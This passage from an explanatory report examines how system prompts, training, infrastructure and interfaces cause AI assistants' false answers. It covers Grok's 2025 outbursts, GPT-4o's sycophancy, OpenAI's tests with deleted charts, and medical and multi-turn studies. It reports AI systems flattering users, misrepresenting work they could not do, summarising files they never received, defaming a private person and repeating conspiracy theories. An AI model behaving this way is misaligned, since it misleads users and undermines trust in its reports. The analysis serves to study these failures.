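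The figures cover only the faults that somebody noticed. Users complained because Claude had suddenly become worse, and engineers could then look for a recent change. A fault present since a model's launch causes no sudden drop, so people may mistake its effects for the model's normal behavior. Anthropic's software was already sometimes dropping the most probable token in December 2024, months before the complaints. None of these companies published a count of false statements with and without a fault, so the contribution of unnoticed faults is unknown.

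## Grok and GPT-4o in 2025: hidden instructions or training

The system prompt, like the servers, is separate from the network's weights, and in April 2026 one line in it made Claude slightly worse at programming. A year earlier, two companies had to explain why their assistants had suddenly begun giving distorted answers to many users at once. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, blamed the instructions it had given its assistant, Grok. OpenAI first rewrote GPT-4o's instructions, then decided that training was at fault and went back to an older model.

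A company can test whether new instructions or new training caused a behavior by undoing one change at a time. If the behavior ends when the company restores the old instructions and keeps the same model, the new instructions were a cause. If it ends only when the company restores the old model, the cause was the new model's training.

### Grok on South Africa

On X, the social network that Musk owns, users can tag Grok in a post to get a public reply. On 14 May 2025, many of these replies turned to "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory about the killing of white farmers, whatever the user had asked. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes one user who had asked about a dog picture and another about a baseball player's performance. When users objected, Grok apologized and then brought up South Africa again. The next day it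 also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust.

xAI announced that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of Grok's account on X at about 3:15 that morning. The statement, which Gizmodo quotes, described a change that directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". xAI restored the earlier prompt and promised to publish its prompts from then on. By 21 May, Grok was answering questions on both subjects from mainstream academic sources.

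This is fairly good evidence that an instruction caused the behavior. The behavior appeared on the day of the change and ended after xAI reversed it, and a model that had only learned a false claim in training would be unlikely to raise it under a picture of a dog. But xAI is the only source for what happened, and VentureBeat noted that the company gave no technical detail of the change. Grok also produced replies saying that its instructions required it to treat the genocide as real, but it may have copied this from its prompt or made it up.

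In an earlier incident, in February 2025, xAI removed an instruction that shielded Musk and Donald Trump from the charge of spreading misinformation, but Grok's answers to the same questions stayed softer than they had been. In April, testers found that Grok still did not repeat its old criticism, although xAI reported no change to the prompt. Something other than the instruction must have been softening Grok's answers by then. The Decoder suggests further training or an adjustment to the model's output probabilities.

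### Two sets of instructions in July

Over the weekend of 5 and 6 July 2025, xAI updated Grok and its published prompt. According to Fortune (2025), the prompt from two months earlier had instructed Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. The new prompt instructed it to assume that media viewpoints were biased, and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated.

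By Tuesday 8 July Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". It also made false claims about a private person. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that Grok claimed to identify a woman in a video still, named an X account as hers, and accused her of celebrating the deaths of children in the recent Texas floods. A video that appears to be the same one had been on TikTok since 2021, and the X account seems to have had nothing to do with her.

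The "politically incorrect" line was suspected first, and xAI removed it that day. But at the end of the week, the company blamed different instructions. According to its statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a code change began adding retired instructions to Grok's prompt at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, and they stayed there for 16 hours. xAI's engineers tested the instructions and singled out three. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another instructed it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third instructed it to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging. xAI said these led Grok to echo whatever views users had already expressed in a thread, including hateful ones.

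Removing lines from a prompt one by one is a sound way to find a harmful instruction, because the model stays fixed. But xAI published no counts, and an experiment that varies only the instructions can't show that the model wasn't also at fault. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that xAI nevertheless blamed the prompt rather than the underlying model. The company was launching a new model, Grok 4, that week, so it had an obvious interest in blaming the prompt.

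The repair doesn't establish whether the hidden instructions caused the outburst, because xAI changed several things at once. It deleted the old lines, rebuilt the surrounding system and announced a measure to block hate speech before Grok posts it. The revised prompt still encouraged politically incorrect claims, but required them to rest on "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". If Grok has had no similar outburst with that line in place, the line was probably not enough on its own to cause the first one.

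The three lines may not have been sufficient either. xAI called them "deprecated", which implies that Grok had run with them before. If it did so without praising Hitler, the lines led to that praise only in combination with something newer, such as the weekend's update or a retrained model. *No, Grok, No*, by the blogger thezvi, also collects bad replies that came before the worst ones, including one about Jewish executives spreading subversive themes in Hollywood. Any that Grok posted before 11 pm on 7 July must have had another cause.

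The best evidence for xAI's account, which thezvi mentions in passing, is that users who opened Grok privately, in its own tab, reported nothing of the kind. If the public account and the private tab used the same model, the difference must have come from the instructions or the material around it. But Read reports in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* that a tester suspected the public account was already running Grok 4. If so, the comparison would prove very little.

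### GPT-4o's flattery

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version praised almost anything. Willison's (2025) favorite example was a joke plan to sell "shit on a stick", which the model called "absolutely brilliant". According to the user, it also recommended investing $30,000. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear.

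OpenAI's first fix, late on Sunday, was to change the system prompt. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects "but found an antidote". Willison compared leaked copies of the two prompts. The old one included an instruction to match the user's "vibe", and the new one included an instruction to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Willison initially blamed the "vibe" instruction, but corrected the post after OpenAI confirmed that it was not the cause. Other observers reported that the instruction had been in the prompt for much longer, which would mean it couldn't by itself explain why the answers changed.

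On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI describes the new prompt as a quick way to reduce the harm in the meantime.

A prompt can suppress a habit that it did not create, so a successful prompt patch is weak evidence of where the habit came from. xAI used the same kind of patch on Grok 4, which often looked up Musk's opinions before answering sensitive questions, although its published instructions did not tell it to. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI promised "a fix to the underlying model". In the meantime, Willison recorded that the company added a line to the prompt telling Grok to give its own reasoned perspective.

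In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. In a longer account, it said that it combines several reward signals in reinforcement learning, and that the update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

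Suppose an honest reply to a bad business plan scores 8 on the primary reward signal and 4 on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, while a flattering reply scores 5 and 9. If the ratings count for 20% of the total score, the honest reply scores higher, 7.2 to 5.8. If they count for more than 37.5%, the flattering reply scores higher, and training favors flattery.

OpenAI's checks missed the fault partly because they also favored what users approved of. Before the launch, the company gave the model to a small number of users and measured their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences and how they used it. These users seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable numbers.

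The rollback is evidence that the update caused the flattery, but it doesn't show which part of the update was responsible. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and the rollback removed all the changes together. To isolate the effect of the thumbs signal, OpenAI would have to retrain the same model without it, and it reports no such experiment. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and doesn't say which system prompt the restored model used. If it was the new one, the anti-flattery instruction may account for some of the improvement. Still, OpenAI blamed its own training, which is a less convenient explanation than a stray piece of code.

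### What outsiders can check

Nobody outside the two companies could repeat these tests, because only the companies had both versions of each model and every prompt. A model's name is also a poor guide to what a tester is using, so anyone who tries to reconstruct an incident two months later may be testing something else. *Spiral-Bench*, a test of how chatbots respond to delusional users, published results for GPT-5 in mid-August 2025. When *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) repeated the test through OpenAI's API in early October, GPT-4o behaved about as before, but GPT-5's behavior had completely reversed.

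Published prompts help a little. *Don't Change My View* (2025) modified Grok 4's prompt to favor a conservative Christian worldview and tried to detect the change from the model's answers alone. The results suggest that the method works on prompts as long as Grok's, although they come from a single variant. Because the method uses only answers, it also can't distinguish a new prompt from a new model.

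Since xAI disclosed the three lines it blamed, anyone could give them to ChatGPT or Claude with the same hostile threads from X, and count the antisemitic replies with and without those lines. Neither xAI nor its critics report having done this. thezvi was "very confident" in predicting that the published "politically incorrect" line would not have produced anything similar in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, but made that prediction before xAI named the other three lines. Read likewise argues that editing a prompt is rarely enough to change a chatbot's whole personality, and suspects new training data as well.

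Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models learn from unfiltered online text and that the new instructions seemed to have encouraged Grok to reproduce the toxic part of it. If Hall is right, and other models would have stayed civil under the same instructions, both the instructions and the training caused Grok's posts, because changing either would have prevented them.

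### Short answers and confident users

Experiments on ordinary prompts show that models differ in how easily instructions make them give false answers. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) at Giskard, a company that tests AI systems, evaluated 17 leading models in English, French and Spanish. They based their questions on both reliable and satirical articles. One question asked which country would send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National, a far-right party, won the elections. In their example of a bad answer, a model describes a secret agreement between France and Italy.

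Each question came with either a neutral system prompt or one that asked for a brief answer, in several wordings so that the result wouldn't depend on a single phrase. Three other models judged the answers by majority vote. The request for brevity made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse at resisting misinformation, by up to 20%. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that a short answer leaves too little room to explain why a claim is false. But Naboulsi found that models asked for long answers invent more citations, so longer answers aren't always safer.

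A second experiment tested whether the models would reject false or controversial claims when users expressed different levels of confidence in them, with phrases such as "Could it be true that", "Many people seem to agree that" or "I firmly believe that". In 10 of the 17 models, more confident wording significantly reduced the share of claims rejected, by up to 15%. Only the wording changed, so this is good evidence that a user's tone can cause a false answer. Both figures are maximums, and the average effect was smaller.

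Models released since then still respond to such cues. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o but still averaged nearly one sycophantic act per turn in ChatGPT's interface. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Grok 4.6, in multi-turn conversations. A system prompt that told them to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight. No prompt had caused that sycophancy, so the result confirms that a prompt can hide a behavior that has another origin, as OpenAI's patch did.

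With the accuracy prompt, the models failed more of the 110 conversations in *FIGS* that test whether a model affirms users when they deserve it. About half of the new failures were severe. On a smaller set of conversations, a shorter accuracy prompt also increased failures in three of four assistants, and one that explicitly allowed warmth did so in two. An operator who adds "be accurate" to a prompt may therefore get an assistant that corrects people who were right to expect support.

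### False premises in the question

A user can also mislead a model by asking about something that isn't there. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured this with pictures. The researchers asked three models how many objects each picture contained and kept the pictures that a model had counted correctly. They then asked that model to describe one to five objects too many, for example "the four waterlilies" in a picture of three. The models usually gave the true number when a picture contained up to four objects, but when it contained more, they accepted the false number in as many as 80–90% of cases. In one case, a model described fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine.

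Next, the researchers looked for the responsible attention heads, the separate units that make up a transformer's attention. In each model, they disabled the three to ten heads that contributed most to copying the false number. As a control, they disabled the same number of random heads from the same layers. They kept the prompts the same.

| Model | False number, all heads on | False number, random heads off | False number, selected heads off | True number, all heads on | True number, selected heads off |
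|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 42.6% | 37.8% | 1.4% | 45.7% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 56.5% | 54.6% | 3.2% | 37.7% | 70.7% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 64.1% | 58.3% | 10.2% | 30.5% | 70.9% |

Accuracy on ordinary counting stayed about the same or improved slightly. Either correcting the question or disabling a few heads removes most of the false answers, so the prompt and the network are both causes. These models are small, and describing pictures may differ from answering questions about facts, but few experiments change both the prompt and the network so cleanly for the same error.

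False premises matter in programming too. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave 17 models impossible coding requests. When a request relied on a nonexistent package, the models went along with it 94% of the time for JavaScript and 87% for Rust. The framing of a request also affected the rate. Two-thirds of the hallucinated responses expressed no doubt, and 43% contained code that would run, so the only sign of the error was a false statement. Stronger models hedged more often on the same requests.

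### Blaming the user

Musk's first explanation for Grok's posts in July, that it had been "too compliant to user prompts", was partly right. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok, and according to PC Gamer, Musk later said a fault in the system prompt had let people manipulate it. But Engadget notes that some of the Nazi references came without any goading, and in May Grok brought up South Africa unprompted when users asked about a dog or a baseball player.

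The experiments support a modest version of the more general charge that people get false answers because they prompt badly. Users get better answers if they ask whether something is true before asking for details and keep their own opinion out of the question. Politeness and small talk matter less. *HACK* (2025) opened questions with everyday phrases such as "Could you help me with some tricky question?" and found similar patterns of hallucination in a Mistral model whichever wording it used.

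Blaming the user is a weak explanation of why assistants give false answers. The request for brevity in *Phare* and the instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's behavior were both in system prompts, which are the operator's responsibility. When the user's own words did mislead a model, it was mostly because the user was mistaken or had left something out. *Phare* also tested requests that omitted a detail a software tool needed, such as a search setting, and models tended to invent the detail when they should have held off using the tool.

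Seven of the 17 models in *Phare* showed no significant loss of accuracy when users sounded sure of themselves, so an assistant need not give in to a confident tone. A customer who tells a shop's assistant "I'm certain you take returns for 60 days" has written a bad prompt by the usual advice, but is also the customer who most needs to be told that the limit is 30 days.

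## Missing files and medical advice: what the user interface contributes

A carefully worded question can still get a false answer if the attached file never reaches the model. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) describes assistants that summarize contracts and medical records they have not seen, complete with headings and recommendations. Hetzscholdt credits the essay to Claude, so it is more useful as a description of the problem than as a source of figures.

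### How an upload fails silently

Suppose a customer sends the online shop's assistant a scanned receipt and asks whether it is too late to return the boots:

1. The chat window sends the file to the shop's server and displays its name above the customer's message.
2. Software on the server tries to extract the text. A scan is only a picture of a page, so this software finds no text in it.
3. The software adds nothing to the model's input. It raises no error, because the extraction ran normally and returned an empty result.
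4. The network receives the question, perhaps with the file's name, and writes a likely answer, such as that the customer has nine days left.

An upload can also fail partway through, a link can lead to a login page, and the software can cut off the end of a long document. A missing ending is especially hard to notice because a summary of the remaining text may be accurate.

File handling is part of the system architecture, so the lost text is a software fault, like the ones in Claude's servers. The interface contributes by displaying the file's name as if the model had read the file. If the interface had shown that the software found no text, the customer could have typed in the purchase date.

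Users rarely catch such errors, because they often ask for a summary to avoid reading the document. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarize a co-authored paper that analyzes poems about environmental change from community workshops in Manchester and Bristol. Claude reported that poetry boosts memory by 27%, but the paper did not study memory and contains no such figure. An invented number on an unrelated subject suggests that Claude wrote the summary without the text, although models sometimes fabricate details even when they have the right document.

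### OpenAI's test with deleted images

To test how its models respond when part of a request is missing, OpenAI removed all the charts from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers (*GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). It classified 87% of o3's responses as deceptive, meaning that they misrepresented what the model had done, compared with 9% for o3's successor, gpt-5-thinking.

Both models were missing the same charts, so the missing file alone can't explain the false answers. It creates the opportunity for one, and the model's training affects whether the model admits the gap. OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on tasks that it had deliberately made impossible, for example by deleting important content from the request or disabling a tool, and had rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't do them. The system card reports three related tests as well:

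| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about deleted charts: deceptive responses | 87% | 9% |
| Web research with broken tools: deceptive responses | 61% | 11% |
| Programming tasks: deceptive responses | 47% | 17% |
| Questions the model should decline: share declined | 44% | 53% |

The pattern of results supports OpenAI's explanation. The model improved most on deleted charts and broken tools, which closely resemble the tasks it had trained on. It improved much less on the last test, which includes many other kinds of unanswerable question. It seems to have learned to recognize certain gaps more than to report in general that it can't answer. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, though, because the two models differ in other ways and OpenAI reports no version of gpt-5-thinking without this part of its training.

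Ordinary tests may encourage models to answer questions about images they haven't seen. The Decoder reports an experiment in which researchers removed the images from image-based tests, and models kept up to 99% of their usual accuracy on the medical ones. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays, and it beat both the leading models and radiologists. A developer who rewards right answers to such questions could therefore be rewarding guesses based on the wording, and a right answer is poor evidence that the model received the file.

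### The Oxford medical study

Information can also get lost even when every file arrives, because people don't know what to type. In the Oxford-led study *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,298 adults in Britain. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday medical problems and agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

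The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use any source they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants read a scenario, looked for help, and then chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered. An answer counted as correct if at least one of those conditions was on the doctors' list. Each group gave 600 answers.

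Bean and colleagues also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, which named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. Participants who used the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high as theirs. Participants with a model chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group.

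The conversations show where the information went missing:

| A relevant condition appeared in | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer when it had the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's opening message left out important details. Only seven of those participants mentioned further symptoms later. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which gave the model little room to suggest anything else.

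Participants also left some of the information they received out of their final answers. On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but participants named one at the end only about half as often. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants eventually listed, 38.7% were correct, so they were barely better at picking out the right suggestions than chance.

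The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model recommended an Australian emergency number.

### Whether a better interface would help

Bean and colleagues gave all three groups with a model the same kind of chat window, so their study can't show how much a different interface would have helped. It does show that the participants needed to be asked about their symptoms, as doctors routinely do, because patients often don't know which ones matter. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 of them, the diagnosis that doctors reached from the referral letter and the patient's history matched their final diagnosis.

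*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of conducting a conversation with the same model. In Google's health app, 802 American adults used either a chatbot with minimal instructions or an assistant that guided them through preparing for a doctor's appointment. The guided assistant collected details about the problem, helped participants decide what to ask the doctor, and wrote a summary. Participants rated it significantly higher, as did clinicians who didn't know which version they were rating.

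This is good evidence that the structure of a conversation matters, because both groups used the same network. But the study measured how well people had prepared for an appointment, not whether they identified their illness. The structure also came largely from how the developers directed the model, so a company might get much of the benefit without changing the chat window. The clinicians' ratings did not correlate significantly with the participants', so a company that measures only user satisfaction could miss problems that a doctor would notice.

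A better interface wouldn't prevent every medical error. In February 2026, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reported on a test of OpenAI's health product, which had launched the month before. Clinicians wrote the 60 test cases, so no patient had to decide what to mention. The product still recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies. For example, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours for impending respiratory failure. It handled strokes and severe allergic reactions correctly. The models in the Oxford study also chose the right level of care only 56.3% of the time when they had the full scenario.

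The Oxford results date from autumn 2024, and current models may be better at asking about missing symptoms. Bean and colleagues warn that higher scores on medical exams won't show whether they are. The three models in the study did well on exam questions about the same conditions, but those scores hardly predicted how well participants would do.

### The same information in one message or several

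A chat window encourages people to give information piece by piece, which can produce a false answer even if the model eventually receives everything it needs. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 instructions for tasks such as programming, arithmetic and summarizing into short pieces. In one problem, Jay wants 60 snowballs and can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. Jay gains 12 an hour, so the answer is five hours. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready, then gives the speed, the target and the melting rate in separate messages. A model that answers "three hours" before it learns about the melting has to abandon that answer to reach the correct one.

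The researchers tested 15 models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. On average, performance was 39% lower when the pieces came in separate messages. To check that the splitting hadn't removed or garbled anything, they also put all the pieces into one message as a list. The models then kept 95.1% of their original performance, so most of the loss came from spreading the information out. Performance dropped even though the models had an advantage in the longer conversations, where they could try again after each new message.

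The models lost more reliability than ability. Scores in their better attempts fell by an average of 16%, but the gap between better and worse attempts at the same instruction more than doubled. In a smaller experiment with two models, splitting an instruction into just two messages caused the problem. Choosing tokens less randomly barely helped.

Laban and colleagues found that models often proposed full solutions too early, filled in missing details with assumptions and then relied on their earlier answers. They tried two ways of reminding the model what the user had asked for. The scores below, out of 100, are averages over four of the tasks.

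| How the model received the information | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All the pieces listed in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per message | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One new piece per message, repeating the earlier ones | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| One piece per message, then a recap of them all | 76.6 | 66.5 |

The recap recovered about half of the loss. Its last message contained the same information as the single list, but GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower, so the earlier conversation must have hurt its performance. This supports the researchers' advice to have the model summarize all the requests and then start a new chat with the summary, as reported in The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. The user should check the summary first, since any mistake in it would carry over.

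*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of the loss in longer conversations comes from the model's own earlier replies. The researchers replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", left the user's messages unchanged, and had the model write the final answer again. Scores rose by only 2.7 points out of 100 on average, so the earlier replies explain only a small part of the loss in most conversations. Sometimes, though, a single reply matters a great deal. The researchers also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than with a single message, and in 63.7% of them at least one replacement improved the result. This figure somewhat overstates the effect, because each conversation had about six chances to improve and a model can do better on a second attempt by luck. But on a subset of conversations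 with one model, replacing a reply helped more than running the conversation again.

### How later models do

Newer models still have this problem. When Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, the average loss fell only from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder. Some models lost just 10–20% on Python programming. Li and colleagues, whose five models included GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, found that the size of the loss depended on both the model and the task. A model that did better with a single message did not necessarily lose less over several.

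Giving the model a search tool doesn't solve the problem either. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that models lost accuracy over several messages both with and without retrieval. GPT-5.6 Luna scored highest in the study but still lost an average of 5.4 points on a measure of how closely its answers matched the expected ones. It did significantly worse in 28 of 35 combinations of search method and question set.

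All these experiments used simulated users, which is a serious limitation. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with a model playing a patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and its scores across scenarios were unrelated to theirs. Laban and colleagues expect real conversations to go worse than their simulated ones, because their simulated user always supplied everything the model needed and real users change their minds.

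*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used medical conversations based on real patients' questions. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the opening question to 59.0 on the next, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. These conversations are closer to how people use assistants, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of splitting up information, because the later questions differ from the first and may be harder.

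In the controlled tests, changing either the format or the model could prevent the error. A form that collects all the details before the model answers would avoid the early guess about Jay's snowballs. A model could also prevent the error by waiting for the missing numbers, or by recalculating from scratch when they arrived. The chat format therefore contributes to the error, but the network and its training determine how much harm the format does.

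### Causing a false answer and making people believe it

An interface that hides a failed upload helps cause a false answer, because a clearer one would have led to a different answer. In other cases the answer would be equally false in any interface, and the interface affects only whether people believe it. In some of the Oxford study's failures, the assistant made a correct suggestion that the participant didn't use, so they fit neither category.

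The way an answer is written can affect whether people believe it, even when its claims stay the same. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an online experiment in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar tested this with 477 people. Participants believed they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each chose a question from a list and received false information in either a more or a less conversational style. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. People who received the more conversational version found the information more credible.

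The researchers put the false claims in both versions, so the style can't have caused them. A model's tone also comes from its training and system prompt, not only from the interface. An operator could give an assistant a plainer tone to make it less persuasive when it is wrong, but people might then also trust it less when it is right.

Arguing with the assistant is an unreliable way to detect its mistakes. Axios describes a Harvard study in which Boston Consulting Group consultants challenged answers they believed were wrong. The more they pushed back, the more the model used persuasion techniques such as flattery.

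### Warnings, sources and confidence marks

Many assistants display a short warning that they can make mistakes. Liao and Sundar compared no warning, a small warning icon, and two kinds of button that let people check whether evidence supported the answer. One button was optional, and participants had to click the other before they could continue. The icon alone did not make people more skeptical. Trust fell only among those who clicked a button, who were also less likely to accept the false claims.

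This is encouraging for the buttons, but the optional one is hard to judge because the participants who used it, nearly half of those given the option, may have been more suspicious to begin with. The compulsory button avoids this problem, but people who click it dozens of times a day may stop reading what it shows. In a real product, the check would also have to find the error. The experiment tested only one icon, and a more specific warning, such as one beside a doubtful sentence, might work better.

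A warning can also make people doubtful without changing what they do. According to a review described by Analysis Group (2026), a consulting firm, researchers often fail to distinguish between suspecting that an answer is wrong, checking it, and relying on it in a decision. Someone may suspect an answer and still act on it because checking takes too long. Studies that measure only how credible an answer seems can't show whether a warning would prevent a bad decision.

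Displayed sources make answers easier to check, but they help only if someone opens them. Air Canada's chatbot linked to the correct policy, and Jake Moffatt still relied on the chatbot's answer. Illingworth asks for the original source every time and says this takes about two minutes. That is reasonable for a claim in a lecture, but few people would do it for every sentence of a long answer. Links can also make a false answer look better supported than it is. The legal research tools, for example, cited real cases that didn't support their answers.

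Confidence marks, such as a percentage or a colored label beside each claim, work only if the model can estimate its own accuracy well. Kalai and colleagues found that leading models overrate their answers, and Guo and Li showed that a model with limited memory can be equally confident of true and false facts. Marks based on such estimates would rate some false claims highly, which could do harm because people already take confidence as a sign of accuracy. One participant in the Oxford study explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

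For missing files, the software can count the words it extracted and the pages it cut off without relying on the model's confidence. Hetzscholdt's essay recommends that assistants report what they actually read. A notice that the software found no words in the customer's receipt would be correct even if the model assigned full confidence to the claim that nine days were left.

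## How to test which part caused a false answer

A false answer doesn't show which part of the assistant caused it. Researchers have tried to find out by auditing large numbers of answers, by calculating scores for how much each part contributed, and by planting errors in known places. A company that runs an assistant can also swap its parts one at a time, which gives the best evidence about a particular error.

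### The European news audit

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes an audit of news answers that the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of four assistants. The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" Journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written each one.

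| Share of answers with a significant problem | All four | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 45% | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% |
| Sourcing | 31% | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% |

An answer had a sourcing problem if the page it cited didn't support its claims, or if it cited nothing. The 45% includes these answers, so it isn't the share of false answers, although the headline of Josh Bersin's article on the study presents it that way. The journalists found significant inaccuracies in 20% of the answers, with little difference between the four assistants (18% to 22%). Gemini did much worse overall mainly because of its sourcing. 42% of its answers had no link to a specific page.

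The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it hoped to continue the research on a rolling basis. But there is probably no later edition yet, since *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, July 2026), an article about an EBU event, still gives the October 2025 figures.

The audit shows how often these products fail, but not why, because they differ in their models, search software and instructions all at once. For example, 54% of Gemini's answers credited information to a source, often one of the broadcasters, without a link that supported the attribution. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of its answers. The EBU suspects, but isn't sure, that the cause was the wording of the questions, each of which began with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible". All four assistants received this request, so it can't be the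 whole explanation. Asking Gemini the same questions without the request would have shown whether it contributed, but the study didn't do this.

Changes over time are just as hard to explain. The share of BBC-graded answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in the BBC's first study to 37% in this one. The assistants may have improved, but the BBC had also switched from paid to free versions of some of them. It had also chosen the new questions further in advance, so they were less likely to concern fast-moving stories, which are difficult for assistants.

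The pages an assistant cites sometimes suggest what went wrong. In May 2025, Gemini described Donald Trump's re-election as only a possibility, although the White House page it cited had the correct information, so it seems to have misread the page. When asked what NATO does, Copilot relied on a 2022 video and a 2014 article, so the problem seems to be old documents. To confirm either explanation, someone would have to give the assistant a different page and ask again.

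Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes an audit of six chatbots on emerging news. The audit found large differences between regions and that the chatbots performed poorly with imperfect prompts. The second finding is closer to an experiment because a researcher can change the prompt and keep everything else the same.

### Scores that divide the blame

To divide the blame between prompt and model, Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen measure how often several models give false answers to several kinds of prompt. In *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*, they then calculate two scores from these rates:

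PS = (1/n) × Σᵢ |H(Pᵢ, M) − H̄(M)|

MV = (1/m) × Σⱼ |H(P, Mⱼ) − H̄(P)|

- PS is prompt sensitivity, the average amount by which a model's rate of false answers moves as the prompt changes.
- MV is model variability, the average amount by which the rate moves as the model changes and the prompt stays the same.
- H(P, M) is the rate of false answers from model M with prompt P.
- H̄(M) is model M's average over all n prompts, and H̄(P) is prompt P's average over all m models.

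If a model gives 10% false answers with one prompt and 30% with another, its average is 20% and its PS is 0.10.

The paper classifies errors as "prompt-dominant" when PS is high and MV is low, and as "model-dominant" when the reverse is true. Errors have a "mixed origin" if both scores are high and are "unclassified" if both are low, a category the paper equates with random noise. The cut-off between high and low is the median score of the models tested, 0.079 for PS and 0.057 for MV.

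| Model | PS | MV | Label in the paper | Label that the cut-offs give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 (13B) | 0.091 | 0.045 | Prompt-dominant | Prompt-dominant |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 0.083 | 0.062 | Mixed origin | Mixed origin |
| Gwen | 0.079 | 0.057 | Mixed origin | Exactly on both cut-offs |
| Mistral 7B | 0.078 | 0.053 | Mixed origin | Unclassified |
| DeepSeek 67B | 0.060 | 0.080 | Model-dominant | Model-dominant |

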